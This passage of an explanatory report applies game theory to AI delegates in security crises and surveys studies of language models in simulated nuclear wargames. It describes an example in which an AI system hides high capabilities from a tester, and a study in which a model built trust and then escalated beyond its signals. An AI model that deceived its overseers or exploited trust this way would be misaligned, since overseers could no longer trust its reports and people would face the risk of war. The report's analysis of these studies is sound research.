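If the challenger knew that the defender was irresolute, it would escalate in its turn, and the defender would concede. The defender would expect this and concede at once. But when the challenger doesn't know, both kinds of defender escalate, so the challenger still sees an even chance that the defender is resolute. At those odds, escalating would be worth −4.6 to the challenger, so it concedes. The irresolute defender prevails 90% of the time, even though it fears war more than the challenger does, and the other 10% of the time there is a war that neither side chose.

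AI delegates could add to this kind of risk, because leaders can decide to put their forces on alert but can't be sure how the two sides' machines will react to each other. Suppose this doubles the risk at the first step to 20%. An irresolute defender that knows about the increase no longer dares to bluff, and the risk of war stays at 10% because half as many defenders escalate at twice the risk. But if leaders on both sides still believe the risk is 10%, both kinds of defender escalate and the risk of war is 20%, so the danger comes mainly from not knowing how risky the machines are.

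### The electronic mail game

All these examples depend on beliefs about beliefs, also called higher-order beliefs. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used what he called the electronic mail game to show that even when both sides know a fact, and each knows that the other knows it, further levels of belief can matter a great deal.

The game can be retold with two states whose forces are on guard. With probability 0.3 conditions are safe, and if both states stand down they get 4 each. A state that stands down alone loses 6, and one that stays on guard gets 0. If conditions aren't safe, staying on guard is always best. Only State 1 can tell whether conditions are safe. If they are, its computer automatically sends State 2 a message. State 2's computer automatically confirms receipt, State 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and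 the exchange stops when one is.

If State 2 receives nothing, conditions are almost certainly unsafe, so it stays on guard. If State 1 has sent its first message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. So there is a 50.25% chance that State 2 heard nothing and is on guard. Standing down is worth at most 0.4975 × 4 − 0.5025 × 6, or about −1, so State 1 stays on guard too. State 2 then faces the same problem if it has received one message but no reply to its confirmation. The argument repeats at every step. Even after a hundred messages, when both sides know that conditions are safe, neither stands down.

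The two states would do better if State 1 could send only one message and State 2 couldn't confirm it. There would then be an equilibrium in which both stand down whenever the message arrives. State 1 would be 99% sure that State 2 would also stand down, and its expected payoff from standing down would be 3.9. Automatic confirmations between two states' AI systems might therefore do harm, although they look like an obvious safety measure.

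Most real people would stand down after a few confirmations, because they don't follow the argument all the way back to the first message. Their limited reasoning helps them here, and an AI delegate that did follow the argument might not stand down in cases where two human diplomats would.

### Does deeper reasoning make the trap worse?

In the first version of the attack example, deeper reasoning is also harmful. A state with k = 1 holds if it considers only the 10% who want to attack. If it reasons one step further and also considers those whom the 10% frighten, it strikes.

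Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the effect of reasoning depth in a simulation of two civilisations in space that can't communicate. Each grows stronger over time, and can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker target within range. A level-1 civilisation assumes the other acts at random, and a level-2 civilisation assumes the other is at level 1. In the main experiments, the stronger civilisation thinks the weaker one may overtake it.

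When attacking was free, the stronger civilisation always attacked, at either level. When attacking had a moral cost of 0.1, where being destroyed cost 1, the results for the stronger civilisation were:

| How it reasons | How often it attacked |
|---|---|
| **Level 1** | More often the surer it was of being overtaken |
| **Level 2, knowing that the other also found attacking costly** | Never |
| **Level 2, with a 50% chance that attacking was free for the other** | Up to about 23% of the time |

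The table doesn't support the title's suggestion that deeper reasoning makes the trap worse, at least as a general rule. Moving from level 1 to level 2 stopped the attacks, because the stronger civilisation now understood that the other had nothing to gain by attacking it. Some attacks returned when it was unsure of the other's intentions, but that result is uncertain, since the margin of error on the 23% was almost 25 percentage points. Kuusela and Roy also didn't test doubtful intentions at level 1, so they can't say what deeper reasoning contributed to those attacks.

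Deeper reasoning about rivals seems to reduce fear in some cases and spread it in others. A level-1 civilisation is afraid because it thinks its rival acts at random, and one more step of reasoning corrects that mistake. In the attack example, a few states actually want to attack, and further reasoning spreads the fear of them. So an analyst who learns that an AI delegate reasons deeply about its rivals should ask what assumptions about them the delegate starts from.

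### When nobody knows who is playing

All the games so far have a fixed set of players. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) asks what happens if a player can't be sure that its list of players is complete. It finds that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of whether to strike a newly discovered neighbour assume a known set of players. Its own examples are civilisations in space and open networks of autonomous AI agents. Governments know which other governments exist, but they may not know about a secret alliance or whose agents are active on their networks.

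Dam's player wants to survive as long as possible. It has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Someone it hasn't noticed might attack it, help it or strike the neighbour, and might do so in response to its choice. Suppose the neighbour is certain to attack. Over the three periods of Dam's example, a player that strikes survives for 2.63 periods on average, and one that does nothing survives for 1.91. Striking looks clearly better. But an unseen third party might punish players that strike and protect those that don't. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the player puts the probability of any unseen party acting at 44.5% or less. In general, the limit is

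m/(m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of the favoured choice when nobody unseen acts, a is the chance of surviving a period without being attacked, and n is the number of periods after the first. With two hundred later periods, the limit for striking falls to 3.9%.

An argument for striking first or for collaborating holds only if the chance that somebody unseen will act is below some limit. If the argument assumes nothing about what unseen parties might do, that limit is always below one half, unless the player knows that every other choice would destroy it. If the player fully understands its neighbour and assumes that unseen parties won't help it, the limit for collaborating can approach 100%, but the limit for striking first stays below one half.

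The theorem covers every possible belief about the unseen parties, including strange ones. Above the limit, striking is wrong under at least one belief, but it may still be right under the beliefs that a sensible government would hold. Dam's result is therefore a good reply to the claim that logic alone requires a first strike, but it is much less useful to a government that has some evidence about who else might be involved.

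### When the players disagree about the game

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop Harsanyi's common prior in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, so their players can disagree about which game they are in. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents a game with circles for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. Arrows show what influences what, and what each player sees before deciding.

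An incomplete-information MAID contains a set of multi-agent influence diagrams, one of which is the true game. Each diagram assigns every player a probability distribution over the whole set, representing what that player would believe if that diagram were true. Since every diagram in the set also specifies the players' beliefs, the set covers beliefs about beliefs to any depth. The only restriction is that players must know their own beliefs.

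In the main example, a person tests an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The person can already see which it is, and wants to know whether the system will report it honestly. The system mistakenly thinks that the person can't see its capabilities and is checking whether they are dangerous. It gains 1 if the person deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. It therefore hides its capabilities when they are high, and the person sees that it is lying and doesn't deploy it, although it would always have been deployed if it had been honest. The outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of the true game or of the game the system thinks it is playing.

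Foxabbott and colleagues don't discuss war, but rival states could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose State A thinks it and State B are in a contest of nerve, where a show of force will make B back down. B thinks they are in the attack example and that A would raise its alert only if it were about to strike. A raises its alert to end the crisis, and B attacks. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe. A common prior rules out this combination of beliefs, because if A were certain they were in a contest of nerve, B would have to give that some probability too.

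Foxabbott and colleagues prove that these games have Nash equilibria under standard conditions, but argue that the equilibria are often unrealistic because a player might have to respond correctly to a plan that its beliefs about the other side give it no reason to expect. They propose stopping the chain of beliefs at some finite depth. The analyst works out the best choice at the deepest level, then the best response to it one level up, and so on up to the real players.

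This method would suit AI delegates whose developers can find out how many steps ahead they reason. But the analyst still has to supply the beliefs at every level, and rival governments have good reason to hide theirs. Without a common prior to constrain the beliefs, the analyst can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by choosing suitable beliefs. The method is therefore better for finding possible misunderstandings before a crisis than for predicting what will happen in one.

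## How language models behave in simulated crises

The players in the preceding games have consistent aims, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best response to what they expect, but an AI adviser or delegate may not. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some put language models in charge of states in a simulated crisis, which resembles a real decision but usually has no correct answer to compare with. Others have the models play small games and compare their choices with the known equilibria, though these games look much less like a crisis.

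### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let five off-the-shelf models act for invented nations without human oversight, and scored how far their actions escalated. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

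Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with the details of the scenario.

Later researchers added long games in which the models remember what their rivals did, many runs of the same question, prompts in several languages, and games simple enough to solve exactly.

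### A nuclear crisis with hidden types

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, reports the most detailed of the later simulations. In it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

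One state has more and better nuclear weapons, while the other has the larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each turn, a model first assesses the situation, including its rival's honesty and its own judgement, and then forecasts the rival's next action. It then issues a public signal of its intended action and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides act simultaneously.

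The models choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Whichever side takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. Actions at the nuclear levels also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident, which raises the action by one to three steps. Only the side that has the accident learns that the escalation was unintended.

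The simulation has hidden types, as a Bayesian game does, although Payne doesn't describe it as one. A side's type includes its briefing, its aims and its model's willingness to escalate. The rival has to infer that willingness from earlier turns. An accident adds private information to a side's type during the game, because only that side knows it didn't intend its last move.

A rival that followed Bayes' rule would weigh both explanations. Suppose a state deliberately exceeds its signals 20% of the time and accidentally exceeds them in 10% of the other cases. When it exceeds a signal, the probability that it did so by accident is 0.08/0.28, or 29%. If it deliberately exceeds its signals 60% of the time, that probability falls to 0.04/0.64, or 6%. A state with a record of honesty therefore has a better chance of persuading its rival that an accident was unintended.

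The signals are cheap talk, and a model receives its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the rival took. A false signal therefore can't mislead the model about the turn on which it was sent, but can only influence its predictions about later turns.

Payne set no payoffs and no prior over types, so nobody can calculate an equilibrium. The games show how the models act and explain their actions, but not whether those actions were best responses.

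### Deception, forecasts and nuclear use

The three models behaved quite differently:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins in open-ended games** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins in games with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Actions that matched the signal** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Actions that went beyond the signal** | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| **Average error in forecasting the rival** | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
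| **Games in which it reached level 450 or higher** | 86% | 64% | 79% |

When little was at stake, below level 200, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals. But 70% of its actions between levels 200 and 500, and 60% of those above 500, went further than it had announced. Payne (2026) concludes in *Shall we play a game?* that Claude built up trust and then exploited it. Claude's written reasoning supports this conclusion. In a passage Payne quotes, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

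The percentages probably exaggerate the pattern, however, because Payne sorted the turns by action. A high action is more likely than a low one to exceed its signal simply because more of the possible signals lie below it. The percentages also don't measure how often an action exceeds a given signal, which is what a rival interpreting that signal needs to know.

The models forecast their rivals' actions fairly well on average. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of its rival's action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But the scale is uneven, so mistaking an ambassador's recall for a full-scale conventional assault is an error of only 70 points, while confusing two kinds of limited nuclear strike can be an error of 125.

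GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by an average of 43 points, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. Payne treats GPT-5.2's underestimates as wishful thinking, but some of the error could come from the task, because the models had to name a single action. If a rival usually does something moderate but occasionally jumps to 850, its most likely action is well below its average one, so even a forecaster who always named the most likely action correctly would underestimate the rival on average.

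In 95% of the games, at least one side reached level 450, where the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins, and in 76% at least one reached 850. Payne describes the 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, so a side could reach those levels without firing anything. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

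Threats seldom worked. The rival de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear levels. For actions at level 450 or higher, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. The rival backed off after 27% of the models' 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

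The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. In Fearon's model, war destroys things that both sides value, so some deal is better for both than fighting. In Payne's games, only the balance between the two sides decides who wins, and a concession shifts that balance toward the other side. No deal could leave both sides better off, so there was no bargaining range. Refusing to concede was therefore reasonable in these games, but it is weaker evidence of what the same models would do if the scoring counted the losses of war.

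### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with deadlines. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

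In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a serious nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional operation. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 truthfully announced the campaign it chose. Gemini's prediction was wrong because of GPT-5.2's record and because Gemini couldn't see the signal in time.

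A player with fixed preferences could show the same reversal, even though it looks like a change of character. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a nuclear catastrophe −20, and a sudden nuclear escalation wins with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends in catastrophe. Escalating is then worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. On the last turn, a side that is behind gets 0 if it holds back, so it escalates. With many turns left, it might have a 40% chance of recovering and winning by conventional means, which is worth 4, so it waits.

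GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games is harder to defend. It often wrote that its position was getting worse but still held back, and this never improved its position when it was behind. Payne suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters approve of. On this view, training made the model less ready to escalate but did not rule escalation out. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

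The sample is small. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time, and the same is true of Claude's. The two results also aren't independent, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other. The jump from 175 to 900 is stronger evidence than the wins.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, in which the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack, for example, or planned to overthrow the government. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but argues that each model behaved consistently across different stories. He also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even in a story where only a first strike could save it, which supports his view that the deadline itself mattered.

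### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, at first got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They ran a wargame between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game ended in nuclear use only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

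League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. In an earlier War on the Rocks essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed the models' training texts, which contain much about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson admit that three set-ups with a few runs each are too few to settle this. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

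A player that fights when given a goal and compromises when given none may simply be responding to its payoffs, as game theory assumes. The case without a stated goal is harder to model because the analyst doesn't know what the player is trying to achieve. A government would have the same problem if it deployed an AI adviser without giving it a goal.

Another of League and Dawson's observations is more damaging to the assumption of best responses. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have repeated history instead of responding to its situation. Running the same model many times wouldn't reveal such a bias, since every run shares it.

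Jensen and colleagues collected a much larger sample, about 380,000 answers, by giving eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and varying which state was making the decision. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and threatened to use them in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

Payne's 95% is per game and theirs is per decision, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games that long would include it. The remaining difference could come from Payne's scoring, his counting of threats, or the way the rivals in his games provoked each other.

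A fixed list of options can also prevent models from proposing a compromise. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms-control answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original list didn't allow. Most of the alternatives proposed in other answers were close to an option already on the list.

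Critics could also say that Payne's fictional states, which he modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, encouraged the models to act out the Cold War. Payne replies that a familiar setting lets the models use what they know, and that each model kept its style whichever state it led. He adds that the three models behaved very differently when given the same briefings. The setting therefore didn't fully determine their behaviour, but it may still have made all three more warlike.

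### The same question in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed only the language of the prompt. A model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource and has reached the last of ten rounds. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If it launches them, it destroys Beta and wins immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with Alpha losing, level or winning, and ran each combination 30 times. The launch rates in English and Japanese were:

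| English / Japanese | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90% / 43% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 10% / 0 | 33% / 0 | 7% / 0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 93% / 97% | 88% / 97% | 79% / 85% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
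| **Mistral Large 3** | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 100% / 93% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 97% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 100% / 93% | 83% / 93% | 100% / 87% |

Japanese made the three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro more restrained. The other five launched in most runs whatever the language. French and Portuguese had no consistent effect. When Alpha was winning, for example, French cut Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 0% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53% to 100%.

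Touchent had Claude Opus 4.6 translate the prompts, so a poor translation might have caused the difference. To check this, he told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt in the winning scenario, it launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The prompt was the same apart from that instruction, so translation can't explain the drop. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often wrote about moral costs and millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Without any instruction about which language to reason in, Sonnet had launched 40% of the time with the English prompt, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

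Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. He defends this by noting that other researchers also test models in games. That makes his results comparable with theirs, but the results are limited evidence of how models would respond to a real request for advice. The refusals are another example of a model's response depending on how someone describes the decision.

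This sensitivity to language is a serious problem for modelling an AI system as a player. Translating the prompt doesn't change the payoffs, the odds or the available actions, so a player with stable preferences should act the same way in every language. Random choice doesn't explain the difference either, because a player in equilibrium randomises only if it is indifferent between its options, and translation gives it no reason to prefer one.

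The analyst could keep the theory by making the language part of the defender's type. In the border dispute, the challenger stays out if the probability that the defender will fight is above 0.4. Suppose the defender's delegate fought as often as Sonnet launched when the sides were level. The probability would be 0.93 if the delegate worked in English and 0.17 if it worked in Japanese, so the challenger should stay out in the first case and move in the second. The defender's army, resolve and aims would be the same in both cases. The type would also have to include every other detail of the prompt that affects the answer. The theory would still hold, but it would predict very little, because a rival could rarely observe those details.

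The models' answers also change with the order of the options. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only that order. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models are unlikely to have been exactly indifferent between the options that often.

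Some variation makes sense, because states have different forces and doctrines, and an adviser that understood them would give them different advice. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. In a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had less influence than which state the models advised, increasing the rate of nuclear threats or use by at most about 8 percentage points.

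### Play in games with known equilibria

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had models play a bare version of the Hobbesian trap. In each period, both players attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack a peaceful rival, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then being the only one to hold back. Four models played 320 games, 80 in each version:

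| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| **Two players, unknown length** | 65% |
| **Three players, unknown length** | 81% |
| **Two players who know that there are ten periods** | 100% |
| **Two players who can send messages, unknown length** | 42.5% |

In the third version, theory predicts that both players will attack in the first period. In the tenth period, there is no future peace to protect, so both would attack. Expecting this, both would attack in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. War broke out in every game, but on average only after 1.7 peaceful periods. The models' written reasons included this backward reasoning, but the models followed it only partly.

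The prediction is less definite for the other versions. If the length is unknown and the players value continued peace enough, both restraint and immediate attack can be equilibria. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes but did not assign them numerical payoffs, so there is no correct rate of war. The messages were not binding, but they may have helped the players settle on the peaceful equilibrium, much as declaring oneself a hawk or a dove does in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race.

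The standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, provides a sharper test. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, such as the level of alert that a threat justifies. The leader wants to choose that level, but the adviser wants one higher by a bias b. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the number is in, and the ranges become fewer and wider as b grows.

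With b = 0.12, there are at most two ranges, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The leader chooses 0.13 after hearing "low" and 0.63 after hearing "high". If the true number is exactly 0.26, the adviser would like 0.38, which is equally far from both choices, so the adviser has no reason to lie about which side of 0.26 the number is on.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the adviser and collected almost 40,000 messages. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, for example 0.62 when the truth was 0.5 and the bias (b) was 0.12. A leader who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth. On a scale from 0 (a message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), the models averaged 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. This average excludes one model because it broke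 the required format too often.

This isn't equilibrium play, because if the leader subtracts 0.12, the adviser should add 0.24. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt stated how many ranges the equilibrium has, the models built for step-by-step reasoning gave a correct range in 20–99% of their messages. So at least some of them could work out the strategic answer but didn't use it without a hint from the prompt.

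A leader who knows the adviser's bias, b, therefore learns more than the theory predicts, while one who takes the adviser's number at face value is wrong by exactly b. People in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than equilibrium predicts. But relying on this openness would be risky, because the model in Arghal and colleagues' confidence game bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks.

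In bargaining, a player has to know the worst deal it should accept, which in Fearon's model is its payoff from war. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply chains, cites work by Chen and Huang on suppliers run by language models. The suppliers behaved much like human negotiators, but their behaviour became stable only after someone told them the lowest profit they should accept.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tested bluffing with a game. Each player privately receives a value from 1 to 6 and claims a value at least that high. The higher claim earns points. A player can challenge the other's claim, gaining 4 points if it was a bluff and losing 2 if it was honest.

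In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. There is one bluff for every two honest claims of 5, so a claim of 5 is false with probability one third. The expected payoff from a challenge is 4/3 − 4/3 = 0, so the other player is indifferent about making one. Taken together, players with values of 3 or less should bluff two thirds of the time.

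The models' actual bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. Some were close to two thirds, but no model that Pechon-Elkins and Chun could properly test bluffed with the particular claims that the equilibrium requires for each value. The wording of the instructions also affected at least one model. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the instructions were written as a story about claims and challenges, and about 66% when the same rules were written formally. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed just under 60% of the time either way.

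An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that the models' bluffing converged on the equilibrium rate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated the equilibrium rate for a different set of payoffs. A limit on the length of answers had also caused two models to return mostly blank responses, which the software silently replaced with a claim of 1, whatever the player's value was. Such a claim never counts as a bluff, so the replacements lowered the average bluffing rate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found an error in their analysis too, which had made precise messages look almost uninformative. Simulated crises rely on similar software but have no known equilibrium to check the results against, so such mistakes would be harder to notice.

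After removing invalid moves, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several ways of predicting held-out choices. Assuming a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted these choices at least as well as every equilibrium they tried. An analyst trying to predict one of these models would do better to measure its behavior than to solve the game, provided that the test uses the same wording as the real task.

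## Limits of these models for security analysis

Language models play erratically, which is one reason to distrust an equilibrium as a forecast. Other reasons would remain even if every leader and machine reasoned perfectly, because the analyst would still have to supply a prior, choose among equilibria, list the possible actions, and assign numbers to payoffs and probabilities.

### Do rivals share a prior?

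Harsanyi knew that the common prior was a restriction. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he called a game consistent if a single distribution could generate every player's beliefs, and inconsistent otherwise. He showed that a consistent game has essentially only one such distribution. He advised analysts to use a consistent model unless they had a special reason not to, but he also extended the theory to inconsistent games.

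In the border dispute, an analyst can check whether the two sides' beliefs are consistent by comparing ratios. After an alarming report, the challenger thinks the defender is twice as likely to be firm as soft. A soft defender thinks a reassuring report is 1.5 times as likely as an alarming one. After a reassuring report, the challenger thinks the defender is three times as likely to be soft as firm. These ratios give relative weights of 4 to "firm, alarming", 2 to "soft, alarming", 3 to "soft, reassuring" and 1 to "firm, reassuring". The beliefs are consistent if a firm defender thinks an alarming report is four times as likely as a reassuring one, which it does.

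Suppose a soft defender gives an alarming report a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.4. The weights are no longer consistent, so no common prior exists. The equilibrium still holds, because a firm defender still prefers to fight, a soft one still prefers to yield, and the challenger's beliefs haven't changed. But the 10% risk of war in the original example was calculated from the common prior. Without one, the analyst has to say whose probabilities the figure uses.

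Harsanyi allowed that some inconsistencies between players' beliefs are spurious and disappear once the modeller adds omitted information to the players' types. For example, the soft defender may have seen the challenger's adviser fail in an exercise, which would explain the defender's belief without any difference in priors.

Aumann claimed that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) objects that neither of the model's two possible readings supports this claim. If types only describe what the players believe now, the players never held a prior at an earlier stage, so it makes no sense to assume that they shared one. If there was such a stage, the assumption is not Bayesian, because Bayesian theory lets people start with different probabilities. Morris's *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic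 Theory* (1995) asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

Aumann argued that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This ideal is reasonable for two scientists looking at the same data, but harder to apply to two defence ministries that have spent decades reading different histories of the same war.

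Robert Nau's *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992) offers another justification, which needs no earlier stage. Nau supposes that players reveal their probabilities and payoffs through the gambles they accept, and requires that no outsider can make a certain profit from them as a group. The inconsistent version of the border dispute fails this test. Consider the following bet:

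| | Alarming report | Reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender is firm** | Defender pays 1 | Challenger pays 5 |
| **Defender is soft** | Challenger pays 1 | Defender pays 2 |

All four types expect to gain from the bet. The challenger expects 0.33 after an alarming report and 0.25 after a reassuring one, while a firm defender expects 0.2 and a soft one 0.1. A bookmaker could charge each side 0.05 and make a profit whatever happened. With the original beliefs, which have a common prior, no bet could attract all four types.

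A drawback of Nau's approach is that it drops the Nash equilibrium requirement that players' choices be statistically independent. It also suits traders better than hostile governments, which can't settle a bet on the contents of a secret report, so nothing forces their beliefs to be consistent with each other.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that dropping the common prior doesn't make every outcome possible. There is also a technical reason to keep it: if the players agree about which situations are possible, a larger model with a common prior can reproduce their beliefs about beliefs to any chosen finite depth. An analyst who cares about only the first few levels can therefore assume a common prior without misdescribing those levels, provided that the deeper ones don't affect the result.

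### When both sides use similar AI

Rival governments might come closer to sharing a prior if they relied on AI systems trained on much the same text. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) gives a reason to expect this by showing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. A government that traces its own optimism and its rival's pessimism to historical accidents unrelated to the facts has no reason to favour its own prior. Developers can trace the origins of a model's prior much more easily than anyone can trace those of a minister's.

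But similar training is not enough. Each government would also have to know which system the other was using, and the leaders would have to adopt the system's probabilities in place of their own. The system would have to give both governments the same answer, but in simulated crises, models' advice varied with the language of the prompt and the state they were advising.

A shared model can prevent a bargain if it overstates the chances of whichever state is asking. Suppose two states would each win a war with probability 0.5, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 0.1 of the prize. If the model wrongly estimates for both states that State A would win with probability 0.7, A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.2. They can still agree, although A gets too much. But if the model gives each state a 0.65 probability of winning when that state asks, both expect 0.55 from war. These expectations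 add up to 1.10, more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible.

Shared errors are also dangerous when they affect both sides at once. In the attack example from the discussion of pre-emptive war, with k = 2 for both states, a state loses 2 if it alone strikes, 6 if both strike and 10 if it is struck while holding. Each therefore strikes only if it thinks the chance of being struck is above one third. Neither wants to attack, and both know this.

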